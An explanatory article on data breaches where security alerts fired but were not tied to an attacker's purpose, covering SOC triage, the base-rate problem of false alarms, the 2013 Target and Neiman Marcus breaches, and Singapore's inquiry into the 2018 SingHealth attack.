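# Breaches where security alerts fired but no one connected them to an attacker's intent

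## How an alert becomes a response, and what linking it to intent means

Organisations that hold valuable data monitor their computers for signs of intrusion. Software records activity on each machine and on the network between machines, and it sends an alert to the people responsible for defence when that activity matches a pattern of possible attack. In many large data breaches, an alert went out while there was still time to limit the damage, but the defenders left it waiting, cleaned up the problem as a routine fault or judged the alert false. The best-documented cases run from the American retailer Target in 2013 to the US Homeland Security Information Network in 2026.

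The security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches alerts and decides what to do about them. In a small firm it may be one or two people with other duties. A large company may run several SOCs or hire an outside provider, according to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US non-profit research company. Most organisations produce more data than any SOC can process, so software does nearly all the watching.

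Someone has to assess an alert to determine whether it indicates an attack. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three terms. An event is anything observable involving computers, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or one that breaks the law or security rules. Most of the response starts only after someone decides that an adverse event is an incident.

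### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose an intruder logged in to a hotel chain's systems ten days ago with a maintenance engineer's stolen password. The intruder has since put a program on the payment terminals at forty reception desks. Every night the program copies guests' card numbers to server X, a machine in the chain's data centre, where another program compresses them into an archive. The intruder plans to send the archive out on Friday, and nobody at the chain knows about any of this.

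The first step is detection. At 02:14 on Tuesday, the security software on server X matches the packing program to a malware pattern and sends an alert. The alert contains the time, the server's name, the file's name and digital fingerprint, the pattern's name and a severity of "medium". It does not contain the engineer's login at 01:50 or the connections from forty terminals that normally have no business with server X. Those facts are in the logs, but none of them matched a pattern. A rule about large archives would have matched, but someone switched it off for this server last year because the nightly backup kept triggering it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how exclusions like this, made to suppress false alarms, accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so some activity may be filtered out before it can trigger an alert. Some filtering is still unavoidable,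 and Nelson and colleagues recommend tools that reduce the events to a subset people can read.

Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to dismiss it, investigate it or pass it on. This alert is forty-first in the night analyst's queue, and she has a few minutes for it. The federal guidance calls for a preliminary review to verify the incident and estimate its severity and urgency. The suggested factors include the importance of the machine, the stage the activity has reached and the character of the attacker. The alert gives no information about the last two. She looks up the fingerprint, finds a generic malware label, and notices that the file has almost the same name as the chain's backup software, which strikes her as odd. Then she fills in a ticket: malware on server X, medium, needs cleaning. The form has no field for her doubt about the name, so the ticket leaves it out.

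At seven in the morning the ticket goes to a senior analyst on the day shift. This is escalation, which means passing a suspected attack to people with more authority or skill. (Nelson and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for adding resources or time, and speak of "elevation" when higher management becomes involved.) MITRE advises SOCs to define their escalation paths in advance, and lists passing information between shifts as an example of the communication a SOC needs. Here the senior analyst has only the ticket, because the night analyst has gone home and can't easily be asked what she saw. If an outside firm runs the SOC, the ticket also passes from one company to another, and the people who understand the alert may not have permission to disconnect the server. The federal guidance therefore says the contract should spell out information flows and the authority to act.

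Investigation can recover much of what the earlier stages dropped, if the logs still exist and someone asks the right questions. An investigator can confirm in ten minutes that there is malware on server X, but has to ask how it got there and what it was for to trace it to the 01:50 login, then to the engineer's account, and then to the forty terminals. Nelson and colleagues tell investigators to work out the sequence of events and to search other likely targets as well as the machine in hand, because a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere, unnoticed by the organisation. The investigator then passes on a list of affected machines and accounts, which tends to leave out which machines nobody examined and how sure anyone is about the point of entry.

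Containment means cutting off an affected machine or account to stop the attacker from going further. At the hotel chain, the server administrators are told to take server X off the network. If they aren't told why, they may well reconnect it at noon when the hotels complain that bookings have stopped, and the engineer's account stays open because no one mentioned it. Software can do some containment automatically. The federal guidance suggests considering automatic quarantine of malware, or automatic transfer of a compromised machine to an isolated network. This saves hours, but it can also mean that the alert is already marked as resolved when a busy analyst sees it, which gives the analyst one more reason not to investigate further.

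### An event and a purpose

Attacker intent is what the person behind an event is trying to achieve. For example, "the scanner found malware on server X" describes an event, while "someone is staging card data on server X to take it out" is a hypothesis about intent.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's reason for using them. The packing program on server X fits its entry *Data Staged* (2017), which describes how intruders gather stolen data in one place before removing it. They sometimes do this so that they need fewer connections to the outside server from which they run the intrusion and are harder to detect. The signs are files copied into a temporary or shared folder and then compressed, but employees do both all the time. *Data Staged* also notes that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, since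 it relies on ordinary features of the system. So an analyst will rarely recognise staging from a single event. She has to infer it from several events and from knowing that card numbers do not belong on server X.

Inferring an attacker's purpose is useful because it gives analysts more to check than the alert "malware on server X", which directs them only to that server. If someone is collecting card data on server X, the data come from other machines, so those machines have a problem too. Some account started the program, and the data must leave the network by some route at some time. Analysts can investigate each of these, and if they find only a technician's forgotten test, they can drop the hypothesis with little harm done.

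The hypothesis also doesn't have to identify the attacker. MITRE uses the term "adversary association" for linking malicious activity to a likely adversary, or to a known group of behaviours, for defensive purposes and without certainty about who did it. The analyst at the hotel chain needs even less than that, only the idea that someone is behind the activity and a guess at what they want.

The two descriptions call for different work. The event calls for deleting the file, which takes minutes and closes the ticket. That is probably the right response to a stray infection that an employee picked up from a bad website. Here it removes one program, but the intruder still has the password and the forty terminals, and by Wednesday night may have installed a replacement that the scanner does not recognise. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating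 Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists this among the common mistakes of incident handling. The advisory calls this playing "whack-a-mole", where the defender blocks an address without finding out what the program is and how it got there, and the adversary changes tactics and keeps access.

Deletion can also do harm. It may destroy the contents of the machine's memory, which could have shown what the intruder did, and it may warn the intruder, who can then hide the traces or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware. If the defenders suspect a human intruder, the advisory recommends nearly the reverse order of a clean-up. They first copy the logs and other evidence, then plan countermeasures that don't reveal what they know. The advisory even warns against resetting passwords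 too early, because the adversary probably has several, and against blocking the adversary's servers too early, because the adversary can replace them cheaply and the defenders lose sight of the adversary's activity.

All of this takes time, and the attacker sends the card numbers out on Friday. Nelson and colleagues point out that a team which deliberately watches an attacker delays containment, and that the attacker may use the delay to gain stronger access or break into other systems. Neither document specifies how long to wait, and it is hard to see how one could. Some idea of the attacker's purpose helps with the decision, because defenders have less time once the attacker has finished packing an archive than while the attacker is still looking around.

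### False positives and the base rate

Even a very good detector usually raises more false alerts than real ones, as simple arithmetic shows. This makes a policy of looking for an intruder behind every alert hard to justify.

Suppose that a company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day and that 10 of them belong to an attack. That share, 1 in 100,000, is the base rate. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. An alert raised by harmless activity is a false positive. On an average day the events fall out like this:

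| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

About 1,010 alerts reach the SOC, and about 10 of them are real, or 1%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from evidence to its probable cause:

P(attack | alert) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

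The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that set off the detector, is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. Here the first is 0.1% and the second is 99%, so a vendor can truthfully quote a low false positive rate even though almost every alert an analyst sees is false. At ten minutes per alert, the day's 1,010 alerts would take about 168 hours to review, a full eight-hour shift for 21 people. An analyst who dismissed them all unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every attack the detector had caught. The detector itself misses a malicious event only about once in ten days.

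The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), in which the Swedish computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied a known error of intuition to computer security. He opens with a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that false positives far outnumber true positives. People tend to overlook the base rate when they guess at such problems, and Axelsson admitted that the answer had surprised him too.

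Axelsson published a fuller version in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It describes a small site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day against at most two true ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and the share of real alarms rises to 66%. Missing some attacks affects this share much less. If the same detector finds only 70% of them, the share falls to 58%. Axelsson concluded that a detection system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises intrusions.

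He had weaker evidence for his account of how people respond to such alarms. No one had yet run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would have lost trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeated old burglars' advice to tamper with an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Field studies of SOCs have since measured how often analysts face false alerts.

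The frequencies in his model were assumptions, which he called subjective, but the logic does not depend on them. Erbacher's 2022 re-examination from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the fallacy still in effect and no clear understanding in the field of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for the SOC: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

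The 1% is an average over all alerts, but an analyst usually knows more than that an alert has fired. The alert on server X is more likely to be real once she connects it with a login at an unusual hour and traffic from forty payment terminals, because several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Those facts were in the logs at 02:14, but the alert did not include them.

### What the records of a breach can support

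Outsiders learn what happened to an alert from very different kinds of records. A reconstruction from press reports may establish that a warning went out and that nobody stopped the theft, but rely on unnamed sources for the reasons. A public inquiry can ask the staff what they thought the warning meant. A regulator's findings may give the exact minute when an alert fired and when someone acted on it, which is good evidence of delay but weaker evidence of its cause. Almost all of these records also start from a breach that somebody later discovered. They cover the one alert that mattered and seldom describe the thousand others that may have been in the queue with it, so the warning looks clearer afterwards than it could have looked to the person on shift.

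## Target, 2013: a Senate reconstruction from press reports

In late 2013 intruders stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retail chain Target. Target had a round-the-clock monitoring team, a security operations center (SOC) and a new malware detector. The detector raised alerts before the card data left the network. The best-known official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, published on 26 March 2014. The committee's majority staff wrote it for their chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, using press reports and outside experts' analyses.

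A kill chain is a list of the steps an intruder has to complete. Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin proposed the model in 2011 with seven steps: studying the victim, preparing the malware, delivering it, triggering it, installing a lasting foothold, controlling that foothold from outside, and carrying out the purpose of the intrusion, such as removing data. A defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. The model also helps an analyst reason about intent. A program that sends data out of a network belongs near the end of the chain, so whoever installed it has presumably completed the earlier steps. The model can mislead when applied after a breach, because it makes every step look like a missed opportunity, even if no one could have recognised the step at the time.

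### The intrusion by date

The intruders began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the card theft, they reportedly sent Fazio emails carrying malware and stole its login details. On 12 November they used those details to enter Target's network.

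Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got from a contractor's access to the tills. The New York Times reported that experts considered the network "remarkably open". Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, answered a similar charge at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 26 March 2014, later published as *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). He said that, as far as he understood, Target did separate the parts of its network properly. He also said that an assessor had found Target compliant with the card industry's security standard two months before the attack. But he could not say how the intruders had crossed from one part of the network to another.

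Between 15 and 28 November the intruders tested card-stealing malware on a few tills, and by 30 November they had infected most of them. A till briefly holds a card's details unencrypted in memory before sending them to the payment processor, and the malware copied them then. The intruders collected the copies on servers inside Target's network.

Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one server. On Saturday 30 November, the intruders installed three versions of a second program there to move the collected numbers out through the company's firewall. They had disguised it as a product of BMC Software, which makes tools for managing computer systems. FireEye, the malware detector that Target had begun installing six months earlier at a cost of $1.6 million, sent an urgent alert for each installation. The intruders updated the program just before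 midnight on 2 December and again just after, and FireEye sent more alerts.

The intruders began sending data out of Target's network on 2 December, according to one of the security companies cited by the Senate Commerce Committee's staff. Over the next two weeks they collected 11 gigabytes through a server in Russia. They sent data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Central time, presumably to hide it in the traffic of the stores' busy hours. On the evening of 12 December the Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. Target confirmed the intrusion on 15 December, removed the malware from nearly all its US tills the same day, and told the public on 19 December, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs reported the breach.

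The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and up to 70 million other records, which held names, postal addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. The Senate staff added the two figures to get as many as 110 million customers. Mulligan told the senators that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total is at most about 98 million.

The dates also limit what the alerts could have achieved. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), the Bloomberg Businessweek investigation that made the FireEye alerts public, reported that the alerts of 30 November and 2 December both came before the intruders began sending card data out. This fits the other evidence for 30 November, which gave Target about two days, but fits less well for 2 December. If the first transfer took place on 2 December, during the intruders' usual hours, it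 came before the late-night update that set off that day's alert. A response on 3 December would probably still have saved most of the data.

### What reached Minneapolis

Target's specialists in Bangalore monitored its computers day and night and were supposed to notify the SOC in Minneapolis of anything suspicious. Riley and colleagues reported that Bangalore notified Minneapolis on 30 November, so a warning got through the first handoff. The public accounts do not include the message, so it is unclear whether Bangalore forwarded the alert as one item among many or added an opinion about what the program was for.

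FireEye had given the program the generic label "malware.binary", which means little more than that a file looks harmful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quoted two consultants who had worked with FireEye, Shane Shook of Cylance and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, as saying that security staff don't usually get excited about such alerts because FireEye provides so little information with them. A program without a familiar name may also be one that somebody wrote or adapted for a particular victim, which ought to make it more worrying, but an analyst couldn't tell from the label alone whether that was the case.

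However, the alerts contained much more direct evidence of the intruders' purpose. FireEye had reportedly decoded the addresses of the servers to which the program would send its data. The Minneapolis Star Tribune, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, wrote that both the Bangalore team and the SOC received these addresses. An analyst who looked them up could have asked why a machine inside a retailer's network needed to upload files there.

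An analyst may not have found the uploads obviously suspicious. The intruders used several relay points, including hijacked servers in Miami and Brazil, and a connection to Miami looks much less odd than one to Russia. The Senate staff suggested allowing uploads only to a list of approved destinations, which would have spared the analyst from having to judge the connection.

Symantec's detection was a further clue, because it concerned the same server and came about two days earlier. Take the illustrative detector from the base-rate example, whose alerts are real about 1% of the time. Suppose that a second tool with the same error rates also raises an alert, and that the two tools' mistakes are unrelated. The probability of an attack then rises to about 91%:

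P(attack | both alerts) = (0.0098 × 0.99) / (0.0098 × 0.99 + 0.9902 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

Real tools will not perform this well, because they often make the same mistakes. An unusual but harmless administration program could easily set off both. Still, the fact that two products from different makers agreed was a good reason to move that server up the queue, provided someone saw the alerts together. No public account establishes whether anyone did.

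No one person was in charge of data security at Target. Mulligan told the Senate Commerce Committee that several teams worked on it and reported to different executives. Rockefeller said this worried him and pointed out that Target had not put the work under a chief information security officer. This division of responsibility could plausibly keep people from connecting clues, but neither man linked it to how Target handled these alerts.

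### Whether the staff ignored the alerts

The Senate staff wrote that Target "appears to have failed to respond" to its alerts. Summaries of the case usually say, less cautiously, that Target ignored them, and MPR News' *Target missed data breach warnings* (2014) attributed that claim to the Senate staff. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 193*, an entry in a public collection of failures involving automated systems, describes the alerts as "ignored by staff". Riley and colleagues wrote that nothing happened after Bangalore's message.

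Target gave a different account on the day their article came out, 13 March 2014. A spokeswoman, Molly Snyder, said that a small amount of the intruders' activity had reached the security team, which "evaluated and acted upon" it. Based on that evaluation, she said, the team decided that the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up". Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* and *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) both quoted these words under headlines that hardly fit them. In his prepared statement to the senators two weeks later, Mulligan confirmed that the SOC had received some of the activity and that security professionals had evaluated it. He left out "acted upon", and neither statement describes the action.

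Target was facing more than 90 lawsuits when it gave this account, so the account may be self-serving. It also does not identify the alerts, so it may cover only some of them. Still, admitting that trained staff looked at the activity and misjudged it was not an obvious way to escape blame.

Target's own figures also make the account plausible. Mulligan testified that the company's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day. Software reduced these to a few hundred events for the SOC, whose staff opened dozens of cases a day. Three hundred events at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, or a full shift for six or seven analysts. The Daily Dot's *How Target easily could have kept 40 million credit cards from being stolen* reports that Target had about 300 information security employees. That was probably enough for someone to look at every event.

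Many commentators had instead assumed a flood of alerts. Shook and Strand thought that Target probably received hundreds of generic FireEye alerts a day, and Eric Chiu, president of the security company HyTrust, told SC Media that organisations often become numb to alarms or lack the staff to review them. None of the three claimed to have seen Target's alert queue. Mulligan's few hundred events are an average across all the company's tools, which makes a flood from FireEye alone less likely. But 30 November was the Saturday after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest weekends in American retail, and the number of analysts on duty that day is not on the public record.

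The two accounts lead to different remedies. If nobody looked at the alerts, Target needed more staff or a procedure that forced someone to open each one. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a similar view in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014). He argued that Target had mishandled its incident response and would have been much more likely to act if it had had response procedures and a system to make sure staff followed them. He mentioned in the same post that his new company sold such a system.

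If the staff did examine the activity before moving on, a rule requiring them to examine it would have changed nothing, and a ticketing system would have recorded the step as complete. The mistake would then lie in the information the analyst had or the question she was trying to answer. She may have been deciding whether one more generic piece of malware needed immediate attention on a holiday weekend, in which case waiting was defensible. Waiting would have been much harder to defend if she had been asking why someone had installed an uploading program on an internal server. This is a guess, since Target did not describe the reasoning inside its SOC.

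The statement does not establish that the team thought the alert was a false positive. The team might instead have decided against immediate follow-up because it believed the malware was real but routine, and that cleaning it up could wait.

### Automatic deletion and the Neiman Marcus case

FireEye could delete malware automatically, but two people who later audited its role told Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's security team had turned this function off before the attack. The Senate staff listed automatic deletion among the ways Target might have stopped the theft.

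Target had ordinary reasons for turning off FireEye's automatic deletion. Shook and Strand told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned it off because the product was known for flagging harmless data as malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. Edward Kiledjian, the chief information security officer of Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, said that security teams typically want to make the final decision themselves. The Daily Dot noted that this puts pressure on them to respond quickly. *Target Breach*, an analyst's post for the research company Forrester, also questioned the claim that the software could have stopped the breach without human intervention.

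That doubt seems reasonable. By 30 November the intruders had infected most of the tills and controlled servers inside the network, and they installed or updated their uploading program five times in about three days. If FireEye had deleted one copy, the intruders could have installed another. Deletion might have delayed them, but someone would have had to use that time to look for them.

The department store chain Neiman Marcus also lost card data in 2013, even though the intruders' malware was deleted from its registers every day. Bloomberg News' *Neiman Marcus Hackers Set Off 60,000 Alerts in Data Heist* (2014) made the case public that February, describing a 157-page forensic report by the consulting firm Protiviti. The intruders broke in on 5 March 2013, explored the network for four months, and collected card numbers from July to October. Neiman Marcus first heard of a possible problem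 on 17 December, from a payment processor that had traced fraudulent purchases to its stores. The company initially estimated that 1.1 million cards had been exposed, and later lowered the figure to fewer than 350,000.

The malware set off 59,746 alerts for suspicious behaviour. Ginger Reeder, a company spokeswoman, said that they came over three and a half months and made up about 1% or less of the daily entries in the logs of the software that protected individual machines, which she put in the tens of thousands. Her figures are consistent, since the alerts averaged roughly 560 a day, which is 1% of 56,000. But many of the other entries may have been routine records that nobody needed to review, so the malware's share of all the alerts, which matters more to an analyst, could have been much higher.

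The figure of 60,000 also exaggerates the number of separate warnings. Many of the alerts came from the same malware, which set them off again as the intruders reloaded it. An analyst needed to understand only one of these alerts, but the repetition may have made that less likely, because harmless software that is wrongly flagged also sets off alerts day after day. The intruders had also given their program almost the same name as the company's real payment software. Protiviti thought that staff may have taken the alerts for false positives from legitimate software, but did not specify why nobody investigated them.

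The daily deletion seems to have been routine cleaning rather than a response to the alerts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Neiman Marcus missed 60,000 alerts about card hack* describes the malware as returning after the registers "had been wiped clean for the day". The central security system had flagged the program's behaviour but did not recognise the program as malicious or remove it. All the registers were connected to a central computer, so the intruders could reload many of them quickly. Each return was a sign that someone still had access to the network, because a stray infection would have been much less likely to come back on every register.

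Neiman Marcus had also turned off a function that could have blocked the suspicious activity automatically. The investigators noted that automatic blocking would have hampered maintenance, such as installing security updates. Blocking might have worked better than deleting the malware each day, since it acts while the program is running. The two cases are not a controlled comparison, and Aviv Raff, chief technology officer of the security company Seculert, judged that different groups carried out the thefts with different tools and methods. Even so, the Neiman Marcus intruders kept stealing cards for more than three months while the company deleted their malware every day.

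### What the Senate staff had to go on

The Senate staff acknowledged that the complete story might not emerge until Target had finished its forensic examination. Mulligan later wrote to the committee that he expected this to happen later in 2014. The staff's sources were much stronger on some points than on others, as a comparison with Mulligan's prepared statement of the same day makes clear:

| Point in the Senate report | Main source | Mulligan's prepared statement |
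|---|---|---|
| Entry on 12 November | The New York Times | Confirms it as the apparent date |
| Use of a contractor's login details | Brian Krebs | Confirms it as Target's belief |
| Working of the uploading program | Dell SecureWorks, from a sample of the malware | No mention |
| FireEye alerts on 30 November and around 2 December | Bloomberg Businessweek | Confirms that some activity reached the SOC, without dates or the name of a tool |
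| Symantec detection on the same server | Bloomberg Businessweek | No mention |
| Generic label and disabled deletion | Bloomberg Businessweek | No mention |
| Justice Department's warning on 12 December | Target's earlier testimony | Confirms it |

Nearly everything known about the alerts therefore comes from one magazine investigation. Riley and colleagues spoke to more than ten former Target employees who knew the company's security operation and to eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, including security researchers and law enforcement officials. These interviews give good reason to believe that the alerts existed and that Minneapolis received them, but they are a weaker basis for explaining the SOC's decision, because people who knew the operation were not necessarily on duty that Saturday. Riley and colleagues wrote that Minneapolis had not reacted "for some reason".

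Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. On the eve of the March hearing, Jim Spencer reported in the Star Tribune that Target had learned of suspicious activity from its own staff on 12 November. That was the day the intruders got in, and the mistake makes it seem that the defenders had over two weeks more warning than they did.

Later lawsuits gave investigators much better access to evidence. Haynes Boone's *Target Data Breach Derivative Suit Dismissed* (2016), a law firm's note, counts more than 100 of them, including several that shareholders brought on the company's behalf against its directors and officers. Target's board appointed a Special Litigation Committee, made up of a retired chief justice of Minnesota and a law professor, to decide whether the company should pursue those claims. The inquiry took 21 months. According to the committee's *Memorandum of Law of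 the Special Litigation Committee* (2016), its members interviewed 68 witnesses, hired a security expert, and had access to depositions and a database of about 465,000 documents from other lawsuits.

In March 2016 the committee issued a 91-page report and decided against pursuing the claims. A federal court dismissed the shareholders' case that July. Under Minnesota law the court had to decide only whether the committee was independent and had investigated in good faith, so the dismissal did not settle how the SOC had handled the alerts. The law firm Freshfields' *Target data breach related derivative suits dismissed* describes the committee's report as "apparently not public". The committee's two members may have learned how the analysts in Minneapolis interpreted the FireEye alert, but Target has publicly explained the analysts' decision in only a few sentences.

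## SingHealth, 2018: a public inquiry into warnings that staff noticed but did not report

Singapore's government held a mostly public inquiry into a failure similar to Target's, and the staff involved had to explain their thinking at the time. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, intruders copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients of Singapore Health Services (SingHealth), a public healthcare group. They also took records of the medicines dispensed to about 159,000 of these patients as outpatients. They were mainly after the data of the Prime Minister, Lee Hsien Loong. Staff had noticed someone trying to get into the patient database on 11 June, 16 days before the theft began.

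SingHealth owned the database, but Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the health ministry's IT company, ran it, secured it and was responsible for reporting incidents. A warning therefore had to go up through IHiS before it reached SingHealth, whose patients were at risk.

The government convened a four-member Committee of Inquiry on 24 July 2018, four days after it announced the theft. Richard Magnus, a retired judge, chaired it, according to a notice from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). The other members came from a cybersecurity company, a healthcare company and the national trade union congress. S. Iswaran, the minister for cybersecurity, told Parliament that the Committee took evidence from 37 witnesses and held 22 days of hearings, which were open except where national security or patient confidentiality was at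 stake (MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack*, 2019).

The Committee published a 454-page report on 10 January 2019. barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), a law blog post, reproduces the report's summary of findings. Tham's *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings* (2019) says the government kept a fuller version secret because it covers the attacker's identity and the weaknesses in SingHealth's systems.

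The public has much better evidence about SingHealth than about Target. The Committee could question the people who saw each sign, and the hearings also revealed messages that staff had sent each other during the attack. The messages are probably more reliable than the testimony, because the witnesses testified knowing how the attack had ended, and some had jobs to lose.

The Committee also found that staff had seen the first attempts to access the database more than three weeks before the date in the official account. In its first public statement, *SingHealth's IT System Target of Cyberattack*, the health ministry said that database administrators had detected unusual activity on 4 July and "acted immediately" to halt it.

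### Four weeks inside IHiS

Healthcare staff connected from their workstations to the patient database, Sunrise Clinical Manager, through Citrix servers. The intruders infected workstations around 23 August 2017, most likely through phishing emails, then lay dormant for several months. From December they spread through the network and took over many accounts, including some with extensive administrative rights. By May 2018 they were connecting to Citrix servers at Singapore General Hospital and trying to reach the database from there.

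The sequence below follows the Committee's findings, except for the January entry. That entry comes from testimony summarised in *Security incident involved in SingHealth data breach never reported*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

| Date in 2018 | Sign | Who noticed it | How far the warning went |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Workstations suspected of carrying malware | The computer emergency response team at IHiS | Nobody reported an incident |
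| 11, 12 and 13 June | Unauthorised logins to the Citrix servers, failed logins to the database | IT administrators | No further than IT and security staff and middle managers |
| 26 June | Similar activity, and the theft of a working database login | Administrators saw the activity but not the theft of the login | The same |
| 27 June to 3 July | Copying of patient records | Nobody at IHiS | No warning |
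| 4 July | Suspicious queries on the database | An administrator of the records system | Other administrators and the security team |
| 9 July | | | Senior management of IHiS |
| 10 July | | | The Cyber Security Agency, SingHealth's senior management and the health ministry |

A failed database login usually has an ordinary cause, such as a mistyped password or a program still using an old one. IHiS kept the connection from the Citrix servers open for administrative tools and some custom applications, so its use was not suspicious in itself. The administrators still found the activity suspicious, and they also spotted unauthorised software. The Committee commended several of them for their vigilance.

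They didn't recognise these signs as parts of one attack. The Committee found that they could not relate what they saw to the methods of an advanced attacker, and that the security department, emergency response team and senior managers had the same difficulty. When the hearings opened, the Solicitor-General similarly argued that staff had not seen what the events meant together (Siew, 2018, *Hackers got to SingHealth through a series of slip-ups, vulnerabilities, COI told*).

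Connecting two of the signs would have made the attacker's intent much clearer. Someone was logging in to the Citrix servers without permission, and someone was trying to log in to the patient database from the same servers. Together, these signs suggest an intruder who wanted the patient records. The repeated attempts make a mistyped password less likely and suggest that the person would try again. An administrator who looked only at the database might have been somewhat reassured because every login attempt there had failed.

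The drop in failed logins may also have misled the administrators. On 26 June the intruders obtained a working login, probably by exploiting a coding flaw in the records software. They no longer had to guess, so the sign the administrators had learned to look for would have become rarer just as the theft began. IHiS did not detect the copying for a week. The Committee later recommended real-time monitoring of patient databases for suspicious activity, which might have produced an alert on 27 June.

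The technical staff responded much better on 4 July. An administrator of the records system noticed strange queries, looked into them and told Katherine Tan, a database administrator. She testified that she wrote a script around midnight on 5 July to prevent further access, according to Wiki.sg's *SingHealth data breach (2018)*. The administrators stopped the running queries, and the intruders made no more successful ones. Two people in different technical roles had acted on a warning within hours, without permission from senior management, who did not receive the warning for another five days.

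### What counted as an incident

The administrators had no framework for reporting security incidents. They were unfamiliar with the security policies and with the need to report incidents to the Cyber Security Agency, Singapore's national authority. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising the first hearings, reported that staff had received little or no training in how to report them. The administrators did tell their colleagues and the security team, but the decision whether to report the incidents further then lay mainly with two people at IHiS.

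Ernest Tan, a senior manager in the security department, was the security incident response manager. According to IAPP, he told the inquiry that the standard procedure allowed a report only after "an actual breach" or a successful compromise of critical infrastructure. A failed login would not qualify, however often it happened. US federal guidance uses a wider definition that includes events that imminently endanger a system. Under Tan's reading, the duty to report began only after the attacker had succeeded, too late for a report to prevent the breach.

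His reading explains the silence in June better than in July. By 4 July a colleague was telling the security team that someone seemed to have got into the database, which would have met even a narrow definition. Arguably, the unauthorised logins to the Citrix servers had already met it on 11 June, since those servers were part of the patient record system. Perhaps Tan wanted confirmation before he called anything a breach. The health ministry's first account said investigations "confirmed" an attack on 10 July, so others may have been using a similar standard.

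Requiring confirmation also meant that staff had to investigate before they could report, and they did little investigating. Tan acknowledged that nobody had tried to find out where the suspect workstations physically were or whether they carried malware. Staff therefore could not confirm a breach and did not report one, so the people with the skills to investigate did not hear about it.

The other was Wee Jia Huo, SingHealth's cluster information security officer, who shared responsibility for incident response and reporting. The Committee found that he did not understand the significance of what he was told and did not try to understand it better. He left the decision about escalation to Tan, so Tan's mistaken definition was enough to stop the warning, though Wee could in principle have corrected it.

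Bruce Liang, the chief executive of IHiS, disagreed, testifying that staff should have classed the June logins as an incident before 26 June (The Online Citizen, 2018). He had the benefit of hindsight, but even the first three days of activity had involved unauthorised access to servers that led to the records of more than a million patients. That was reason to think the activity worth reporting, even without knowing about the later theft.

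### Who pays for a false alarm

By 4 July the security team had much less reason for doubt. It knew of attempts to access 100,000 patient records. A junior colleague wrote in an internal chat that an "attack is going on right now" and that the attacker was already in the network, according to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018). The colleague also urged the team to escalate, according to HRD's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry*.

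Tan did not reply at once. On 6 July he wrote, "Once we escalate to management, there will be no day, no night." He told the inquiry that he had asked himself what he would get out of reporting the matter. His mother had gone into hospital the same day, adding to the strain. The Committee found that he delayed the report because he expected more pressure on himself and his team once management knew.

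The Committee was more cautious about the fear of a false alarm, writing that the evidence "suggests" that the reluctance "may have come from" a belief that a false alarm would reflect badly on those who raised it. The case therefore gives firm evidence of the fear of pressure and weaker evidence of the fear of embarrassment. Both fears give a person a reason not to report, but they work differently, as a simple model can show.

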